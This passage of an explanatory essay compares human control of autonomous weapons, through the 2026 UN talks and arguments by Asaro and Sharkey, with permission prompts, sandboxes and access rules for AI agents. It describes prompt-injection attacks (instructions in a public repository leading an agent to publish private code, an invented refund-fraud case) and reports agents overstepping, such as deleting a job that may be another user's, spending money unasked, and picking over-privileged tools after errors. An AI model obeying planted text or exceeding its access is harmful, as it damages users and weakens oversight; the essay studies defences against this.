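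Brazil and Ireland thought this exclusion left a loophole. If a munition has to search for the convoy for several hours, the convoy may have entered a village by then. Ireland warned in the United Nations transcript for 31 August that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer and further a weapon operates. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if the planners had also determined the circumstances of the attack. Singapore replied that nobody can determine these exactly, since the weather changes and the enemy reacts. It proposed that planners instead take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil rejected this as too weak, because states could still exclude weapons used in circumstances their operators could not predict.

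On 4 September the chair recorded the group's understanding that the exclusion would cover only a grouping the planners themselves had identified, such as a particular formation, and not a category of target. This closes the widest version of the loophole, but a long search for one known convoy could still fall outside the definition.

### What the group changed in 2026

The draft no longer included the measure on perimeters and military objects when the chair proposed also deleting the limit on the number of engagements. The chair did so because delegations disagreed about whether they needed this limit when the text already limited the scale of an operation. Türkiye, South Korea, Russia, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Czech Republic supported the deletion. Ireland, Egypt, Portugal and Mexico wanted to keep the limit, which Egypt called one of the few quantifiable and verifiable safeguards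 in the text.

A state can want an international agreement and still want commanders to have considerable discretion under it. In November 2025, 42 parties to the treaty, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, *Working paper*, 2025). But France also argued that commanders do not always need every measure.

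Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft unchanged or strengthened, and warned that anything less would undo years of progress. The chair nevertheless made further cuts on 3 September, including a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that armies could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He said part of the paragraph on measures now essentially followed the 2023 report.

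The following evening the chair stopped the clock, and the group adopted its report by consensus. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). In the days that followed, delegations named several things it lacked, including, according to France, limits on a weapon's ability to modify its own mission parameters. Türkiye was still explaining its interpretation of a clause on mission parameters only hours before the adoption, so negotiators apparently cut or weakened that clause at the end.

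The table compares the three texts. The last column is inferred from what the chair and delegations said about the report, not from the report's wording.

| Limit | 2023 report | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Yes, where necessary | Yes | Probably kept |
| Duration and area | Yes, where necessary | Yes | Probably kept |
| Number of engagements | Not listed separately | Yes | Probably dropped |
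| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Not listed | Yes | Absent, according to France |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | Not listed | Yes | Probably dropped |

The entries for targets, duration and area are the least certain. The chair and Italy said the report contained measures for putting control into practice, and France did not list these limits among the gaps. But Panama complained that the report lacked some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and that missing guidance could include these limits. Austria said that "important paragraphs" had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still considered the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations.

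### Why other states want binding limits

The main objection to flexible limits is that a state can loosen any limit it sets for itself. The 2012 version of the clause in Directive 3000.09 mentioned only time, and the Department of Defense added area in 2023. That made the rule stricter, but the department didn't need any other government's consent to change it and wouldn't need consent to remove both limits.

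A treaty is harder to leave than limits a government sets for itself. A state that withdraws from the CCW must give a year's notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would follow the same rule. So a government could not lawfully drop its limits during a war, when it would be most tempted to. It could still break them secretly, since outsiders cannot easily see what time limit an operator entered before launch.

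Egypt said that states can treat the measures as a list of options if the text neither names who must act nor obliges them to. Ireland warned that if the measures became only illustrations, the document would do little more than restate existing law. Austria feared that states would adopt many different approaches and interpretations.

Binding limits may also give a cautious state a promise of restraint from its rivals. A government that restricts only its own weapons gives up a possible advantage without getting that promise. Bangladesh told the group that states constrain weapons when this serves their security better than keeping them, and rarely out of goodwill. By that reasoning, a treaty can make restraint worthwhile by requiring it of both sides, but states that expect to lead in autonomous weapons have less reason to sign.

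### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. By then over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues. India had wanted the group to keep deliberating, and the United States had asked for several more years, with more annual sessions and specialised subgroups.

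On 21 November the conference extended the work for two years, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding deal that year.

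The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2025 it adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. States could negotiate a treaty there without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined. South Africa, which supports negotiations, cautioned against moving them out of the CCW because it feared this would deepen divisions between states.

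## The case for a human decision on each strike or action

The delegations in Geneva mostly argue about who should set limits on autonomous weapons. Some critics think limits are not enough, whoever sets them, because a person should decide on each use of force. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, note that the campaign group Article 36 has called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", though others use the phrase differently. AI agents follow a milder version of this rule when they ask users for permission before deleting a folder or sending an email.

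### Why a machine should not decide to kill

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that no use of force may take human lives without an "informed and considered human decision regarding those lives". On this view, the decision has to concern the particular people who may die. A limit such as "only armed men in this valley before noon" describes a kind of person, so whoever set it has not considered the particular armed man who walks into the valley at eleven.

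Asaro starts from the law of war, under which civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. ICRC guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. Someone who shoots at soldiers to defend a neighbour from an unlawful attack does not meet the last condition. Asaro points out that applying these conditions requires understanding motives and circumstances, so they guide a person's judgement rather than work as a sorting rule.

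Asaro also argues from the way armies delegate authority. One responsible person delegates the power to use force to another, and an officer who does so must still oversee the subordinate. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so in Asaro's view an officer cannot legitimately delegate the decision to it.

Neither argument depends on machines being bad at choosing targets. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the law forbids. He argued that robots might obey the law better than soldiers, partly because robots can be sacrificed. Asaro answers that if such software worked, soldiers could use it for advice and still make the decision themselves.

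Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban, objected that people either accept a moral principle of this kind or they don't. Asaro replies that the principle is already implicit in the law, which assumes that humans will interpret it. This only partly answers the objection. The ICRC also holds that the law requires human judgement, yet it would let a commander judge a whole class of warships before launch. To rule that out, Asaro must also claim that the judgement has to be about particular people. That is hard to defend given how ordinary weapons are used, since an officer who orders the shelling of a trench often doesn't know who is in it. But the officer does at least choose that trench at that moment and can look again before the next salvo, whereas someone who launches a munition to search for ten hours has no such chance.

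### Mercy, and noticing the wolf

Some opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to human dignity. They think that before a person is killed, another person should at least have thought about that death. Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that this argument has critics. One difficulty is that a bored gunner who gives no thought to the people he is shelling shows them no more respect than a machine would.

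A more concrete argument is that a person can show restraint. The law of war permits attacks on enemy soldiers but does not oblige anyone to kill every soldier they see. A sniper who could lawfully shoot a soldier eating his breakfast can decide not to. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile until it reaches a limit, so nobody can decide to spare him. Asaro notes that the law appeals to combatants' compassion as well as their judgement. People in war also act out of fear and desperation, which is one of the main arguments for automating the decision. But if a person can only approve or refuse strikes that the limits already allow, they can still spare someone out of mercy but cannot order a strike outside the limits out of fear.

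The practical reason for having a human decide on each strike is that a person may notice something that those who set the limits did not foresee. Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks like a fighter until someone looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. Few people drafting a target profile would think of the wolf. Unlike the moral reasons, this one depends on how well people and machines perform. It weakens if machines learn to recognize such situations, and it fails if the person approving the strike doesn't check the surroundings.

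### Sharkey's five levels of control

Sharkey, a roboticist who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Asaro and two others in 2009, uses the rifle example to warn about how people think. When people think quickly and automatically, as they do when riding a bicycle, they accept the first explanation that fits and don't consider what evidence is missing. Slower deliberation can correct this, but it takes time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it. He therefore ranks forms of control by how much room they leave the operator to deliberate. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent for a coding agent.

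| Level | Control of a weapon | Sharkey's verdict | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | Ideal | The developer types the command |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | The agent offers several commands and the developer picks one |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | The agent proposes a command and waits for a yes |
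| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | The agent runs the command after a short countdown |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable | The agent runs the command without asking |

A weapon can wait for human approval of every strike and still fail Sharkey's test. He rejects this arrangement, level 3, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. At level 4, the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes the strike in time, and he blames the pressure to veto quickly for the Patriot friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, which killed three airmen. He thinks an operator needs full awareness of the target area, an active part in the attack, time to think, and the means to notice changes and abort quickly.

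Asaro also thinks a human in the process is necessary but not sufficient. He writes that a poorly trained person who must quickly approve a stream of targets may be no better than an automaton. This creates a problem for his answer to Arkin, because if targeting software is good enough to advise soldiers, they may soon stop questioning its advice.

### How AI agents ask for permission

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, first worked much like level 3. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it could read files and run a few harmless commands, such as one that displays a file's contents, without approval. It asked before changing anything or running any other command, and the developer saw each proposed command and allowed or refused it.

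OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a boundary and can ask for permission to act outside it. For example, OpenAI (2026) requires approval when its own staff's agents try to contact an unfamiliar web domain. The user can approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. A user who picks the second option is setting a limit rather than approving each action, though probably without thinking of it that way.

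Browsing agents usually ask the user before taking actions with consequences outside the browser. Google's Gemini in Chrome may hand the task back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. It also aims to ask before it sends messages. Another Google agent, Gemini Spark, asks for confirmation before each task that involves web browsing. The user therefore has to decide before the agent has found anything, much as a commander does at launch.

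Some of these stops are firmer than others. 9to5Google reports that before the Chrome agent visits certain banking or medical sites, the browser checks a fixed list and asks the user. Before a purchase, the agent "will try to pause". The list is a hard limit, but the pause seems to depend on the model recognising that it is about to spend money, and models can fail at this. In February 2025 Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI, "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs, according to AARP's summary of a case that Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler made public.

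### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 percent of prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. By August 2026 they approved 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them. The comparison with plans is more revealing, since users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They evidently read plans, although someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another design.

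Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

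Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

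That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), or because the agent was slow or excessive (17 percent), and neither reason need involve danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favourably, noting that experienced users don't step in much more often. In a separate sample of software built on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was visible in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where surprises are presumably more likely.

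### Do people catch a bad suggestion?

To measure how often people approve something they should have refused, a researcher has to plant a bad suggestion and see what they do, because usage data cannot show this. Sharkey relies on an experiment that Mary Cummings published in 2006, in which operators used an interface for supervising and allocating Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at level 3 were significantly less accurate.

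Anthropic's 2026 trial was much larger, with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the ordinary one in a permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

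Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

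The professional testers had little to lose because they were working on someone else's practice project, and a developer might well check a command more carefully if it could wipe her own database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, since it sells the product and reports that business customers who adopt the mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. However, its data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

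The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands got past the classifier, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is an argument for limits.

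### Saving attention for the decisions that matter

Those who favour limits can accept nearly everything Asaro says about the value of a considered decision, but they reply that an approval given out of habit, or in the two seconds before the next request arrives, isn't a considered decision. Limits can settle the routine cases in advance and leave people time for the rest. Anthropic similarly argues that a legal requirement to approve every agent action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

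Confinement greatly reduces the number of approval prompts. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a boundary around its files and network access, prompts fell by 84 percent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the boundary and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. When a second AI agent reviewed them instead, only three led to a question for a person.

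Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), a legal scholar and a philosopher of science, make a comparable proposal for weapons. They slightly modify Sharkey's levels of human control and suggest rules that set the level for each use of a weapon, depending partly on where it will operate and how it will perform its task. An army could then require a person to deliberately choose the target when the weapon is used in a town, but only to supervise the weapon at sea.

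It is less clear that people use the attention they save. In Anthropic's trial, testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent later. Cutting the number of prompts might prevent that decline, but 17 percent is still poor. The way the software asks for approval probably matters too. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, whereas a prompt often shows a single line of code. Anthropic acknowledges that people who are not programmers cannot be expected to judge such a line.

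Google goes further by having the user complete the final step of a payment instead of approving or rejecting the agent's proposal. This moves the decision from level 3 towards level 1, though a hurried shopper can still click "buy" without checking the total.

### Decisions that still need a person

Even inattentive review is worth having when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, which costs about 17 cents at $60 an hour. Suppose one command in a thousand is badly wrong, and people catch 13.6 percent of those, as in Anthropic's trial. If a wrong command costs $50 to repair, the prompt saves less than a cent on average. If it destroys data worth $100,000, the prompt saves $13.60. Even behind a classifier as good as Anthropic's, where people caught only six more commands in 1,053, the prompt would save about 57 cents in the $100,000 case.

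Such cases seem to be rare enough for people to review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, such as emails to customers. But the software must recognise these actions beforehand, and whether an action is reversible can depend on facts that the command does not show. A deleted database can be restored if its backups survive, for example, but at PocketOS the backups disappeared with it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

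A person is also hard to replace when no rule describes the case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found several jobs running on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it may have belonged to someone else. A permission to delete jobs would have covered this, and only the user knew which job they meant. Anthropic's classifier also has trouble judging what a user has authorised. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and in most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

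Prompts help with such cases only if something triggers them. An agent that asks before payments and deletions will not ask before a harmful act that nobody thought to list. To catch such an act, a person must be able to see what the system is doing and stop it, which is one reason to combine limits with supervision, as the ICRC does. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, calls this a fail-safe role, in which a person keeps a weapon's malfunction from becoming an attack on people the law protects.

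For weapons, the case for a human decision is strongest when the target is a person, because death is irreversible and no target profile captures a person's legal status. In that case, both the ICRC's proposed ban and Asaro's principle would leave the choice of target to a human. They differ more over crewed warships and tanks, which the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack within strict limits, whereas Asaro's principle requires a human decision about the crew. Asaro accepts that a treaty could exempt missile defences.

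## Limiting which tools, data and systems an AI agent can reach

Simon Willison's preference for running agents without access to anything they could damage follows the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user gets only the access that the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object. Neither principle depends on the program behaving well. For example, a payroll program that cannot open medical records cannot leak them, even if its author was malicious or careless.

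Security engineers apply the same reasoning to AI agents. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) accept that training makes models propose fewer forbidden actions. But like Christodorescu and colleagues, they want fixed checks outside the model. They add that training leaves no record of why the system allowed an action.

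### Why agents strain the principle

An ordinary phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and anyone with the code can check whether it needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent's task has no such developer or fixed code, only a request in plain language. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track problems. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and needs nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read rather than write, and may have to open a second issue that the first depends on. The right permissions change with each request, and nobody can fully know them at the start.

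Text the agent reads can also redirect it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Developers can't have the agent ignore every instruction it finds, because it has to follow some of them, such as those in a tool's documentation.

Broad permissions make these attacks much more damaging. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub through an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository (a project's store of code) that the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. In an attack the paper cites, instructions planted in a public repository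 led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this, but it would not give the coding assistant enough access for its user's next task, fixing a failing build.

Granting too much access was common before AI agents. The same paper cites an analysis of cloud accounts in which people and programs used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8 percent of which had more access than they needed. If people rarely narrow permissions for a script that does the same thing every night, they are unlikely to do it by hand for an agent whose task changes every few minutes.

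### Five levels of access for a refund agent

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which a developer can narrow an agent's access. An invented example shows what each level adds. An online shop with 20,000 past orders averaging $40 wants an agent to handle complaints. Through its account with a payment provider, the shop can refund any order to any card, send bank transfers and export the customer list. A customer reports that the $38 kettle in order 4471 arrived broken.

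| Level | Rule for the refund agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool list:** which tools the agent can see | Order lookup, replies and refunds, but no bank transfers or exports | It refunds any order to any card |
| **Step:** whether this step needs the tool | No refund tool until a customer has complained and the agent has looked up an order | It refunds the wrong order during a complaint |
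| **Arguments:** which values it may fill in | Only orders by the customer who complained, up to the price paid, back to the card that paid | It refunds this customer without good reason |
| **Data returned:** what it gets back | Item, price and date, but no addresses or card numbers | It reveals what the customer bought |
| **Sub-agents:** what a helper inherits | The helper that examines a photo of the kettle gets the photo and no tools | The helper misjudges the photo |

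Suppose the customer's message also contains a planted instruction to refund every order to an attacker's card. An agent with the shop's full access could lose $800,000 in refunds (20,000 × $40), and more through bank transfers. Taking bank transfers off the tool list still leaves the $800,000 at risk. The limit on arguments (the values the agent fills in when it calls a tool) cuts the possible loss to $38 if this customer has placed only one order.

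That limit works only if the software gets the customer's identity from the shop's login system. If the agent filled in the customer's name as well as the order number, a planted instruction could change both. Surapani and colleagues raise this problem for access rules in general, which may rely on facts supplied by the model they govern.

The last two levels limit what an attacker can learn and which agents they can use. An agent that never receives card numbers cannot reveal them. A photo can also contain planted text, but a helper that obeys the text has no tools to act with, though it could still wrongly report that the kettle is broken. None of the five levels establishes whether the kettle is broken, so a customer who lies may get $38, as they might from a human clerk.

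### Limits on tools and limits on targets

Unlike a target limit on a weapon, a tool list restricts the means an agent can use rather than what it can act on. Taking bank transfers away from the refund agent reduces the harm that one action can do, as a smaller warhead would for a munition, but the agent can still act on the wrong customer. The closest match to a target limit is a limit on the arguments passed to a tool, which confines the agent to order 4471 as a target profile confines a weapon to a type of radar.

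Argument limits are less ambiguous than target limits, because an order number either matches or doesn't, whereas a civilian lorry can resemble a military vehicle to a weapon's sensors. Both kinds of limit fail when the facts behind the label change. The bus in the ICRC's example has the same shape after the army returns it to its civilian route, and order 4471 has the same number after the customer finds that the kettle works and was only unplugged.

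### Three systems that check actions outside the model

*Progent* (2025) describes a system of the same name that checks every tool call against written rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as letting an agent send email only to certain recipients. The rules can also specify what the agent should do instead when Progent blocks a call. Ordinary software applies the rules, so the same call under the same rules gets the same result, whatever the model has read. The shop could write its three refund conditions as such a rule.

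Writing such rules for every request is slow, so Progent can use a language model to write them from the user's request and update them as results come in. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool's result could lead the model to loosen the rules. Zhou and Zhang report that Progent requires approval for any change that expands what the rules allow. This prevents the problem only if the approver reads the change carefully, and people approve most of agents' requests. Progent also checks only tool calls, so the refund agent could still send the customer a false or abusive reply.

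*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data and accounts instead of to tools. An application arranges what it holds as a tree. In a calendar, for instance, years contain months and months contain days. A permission pairs one branch of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. For each call, the application's own code lists the permissions needed. AC4A subtracts those the user has granted and allows the call only if none remain. If the user has granted read access to January 2026 and the agent requests events from 1 January to 15 February, AC4A blocks the call because the permission doesn't cover the 15 days in February.

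The same permissions work for an agent that uses a web browser. AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page with dark boxes before the agent sees it. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission only to read June could not see July or add an event on 29 June. Booking a particular flight and reading the credit card each needed a separate permission. Sharma and Grossman chose requests that ought to fail, and did not measure how often attacks succeed or how many tasks the agent completes. AC4A also cannot easily express a condition such as "less than $200", so the shop's limit on refund amounts would be awkward to write.

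*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which tracks where information came from. It records each exchange between agents, tools and databases as a link in a graph. Each tool carries labels showing, for example, whether its results come from an unfiltered outside source and how sensitive its actions are. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside content to a tool that changes or runs something of moderate or high sensitivity. SEAgent can therefore block these actions once the agent has read something an outsider could have written, without having to detect a planted instruction.

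Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 39.14 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. They measured SEAgent's effect on ordinary tasks, without attacks, using a different test called API-Bank. The share of correct tool calls there fell from 72.97 to 68.29 percent overall. It fell from 74.39 to 50 percent in tasks that needed two tools, but rose in other tasks.

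The two results come from different tests, which matters because a rule strict enough to stop every attack may also stop useful work that resembles one. In the refund agent's case, a customer's message is unfiltered outside content and a refund is a sensitive action, so the rule would block honest refunds along with fraudulent ones. The shop could have SEAgent ask an employee instead of blocking the refund, but employees would then be back to approving refunds one by one.

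### Network boundaries and isolated environments

Limiting which computers an agent can reach is the nearest equivalent to confining a weapon to an area of sea. Engineers commonly run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and add an allow-list of the network addresses they may contact. The sandbox blocks connections to any other address.

These boundaries block actions that a check on tool calls can miss. For example, a coding agent can write a short program that contacts a server directly, and a system that inspects only the agent's listed tools may detect only a request to run a program. A correctly configured network boundary still blocks the connection.

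A sandbox is limited because it has little information about the task. Surapani and colleagues note that it may stop a command that would erase a whole disk, but it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent. They describe a general trade-off in where to place checks. A check close to the model can use information about what the agent is trying to do, but the agent may find a way around it. A check close to the data is harder to avoid, but often the only information it has is that the credential is valid. They recommend layering several checks.

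Limiting the addresses an agent can contact also does less to contain harm than limiting a munition to an area of sea. A munition confined to four square kilometres cannot sink a ship outside them, but an agent that may contact only one email service can write to almost anyone. An allow-list containing only the order database and the payment provider would stop the refund agent from sending customer data to an attacker's server. But it would protect hardly any of the $800,000, because the payment provider can send money to cards all over the world.

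Agents that operate a browser raise a further problem because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about where on the screen they may click would be meaningless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead applies its rules to the requests the browser sends to websites. To buy something from an online shop, for example, the browser must send a request, whichever way the agent clicks through the site. For this to work, the website's developers have to explain what each request does.

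### The cost of blocking too much

Developers can also isolate an agent's tools from one another. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, runs each tool in its own environment and passes messages between tools through a central planner. Ji and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with SEAgent and an unprotected agent. For the ordinary tasks in this comparison, they rewrote each API-Bank conversation as a single request, so the figures differ from those above.

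| Measure | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, one-tool tasks | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, two-tool tasks | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Harmless two-tool tasks blocked | – | 18.31% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks with three or more tools blocked | – | 5.88% | 5.13% |

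IsolateGPT stopped nearly all the attacks but cut correct tool calls in two-tool tasks by more than half. It also took about three times as long as the unprotected agent on those tasks. The people who ran this comparison built the rival system, so IsolateGPT might do better in an independent test. The result is still plausible, because most useful tasks involve moving information from one tool to another, which isolation restricts.

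SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would let a planted sentence influence what the agent writes in a patient's record. A hospital would do better to have SEAgent ask a person in such cases, at least if they are as rare as in this test.

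### Who writes the rules

All three systems enforce the rules they are given, but someone has to write those rules correctly. Sharma and Grossman regard this as the most significant practical limitation of AC4A. An application's developers know best what each of its functions accesses. Outsiders can write rules for a website without the owner's help, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook, but those rules can stop working when the site changes its layout. The agent can still see any part of a page that no rule mentions, so a missing rule exposes data.

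Deciding how powerful a tool is takes judgement. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, had a language model sort 3,264 tools into those that read, those that write and those that administer a system. An independent person rated 150 of the tools and agreed with 82 percent of the model's labels. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the model had labelled the tool "write" and the person thought it had administrative power. A rule that relied on these labels to let an agent use all "write" tools would allow some that this person considered much more dangerous.

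Letting a language model choose the permissions saves work but weakens the protection. AC4A has a mode called YOLO in which a model works out which permissions the agent lacks and grants them automatically. The agent retries until the action succeeds. Sharma and Grossman say this mode is not secure, though it keeps a log.

A correct rule can also lose some of its limits before it reaches the system that enforces it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to a person named Alice. The software records this correctly but then issues the agent a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver the summary, or anything else, to Bob. To prevent this, the service must receive the limits on recipient and content, or another check must apply them before the request arrives.

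### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Agents often pick a more powerful tool than they need from those they are permitted to use. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. Three of its six tools make the change through the normal personnel process. The other three can also make it but have far more power. They can, for instance, write directly to the database or use master credentials to change every company directory at once. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds.

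Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of the tasks, and the small model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Failures of the ordinary tools made such choices much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

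Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test in October with eight models, including four of the six worst. Two of those four stayed above 30 percent, but DeepSeek-v3.2's rate fell from 31.8 to 18.6 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 55.9 to 12.9 percent. The two teams ran the models differently, which may explain part of the change, so the exact rates are uncertain. The newest models may also do better than any of these.

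The original measure is too lenient in one respect, because it does not count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then turns to a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18 percent of tasks by the original measure, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3 percent.

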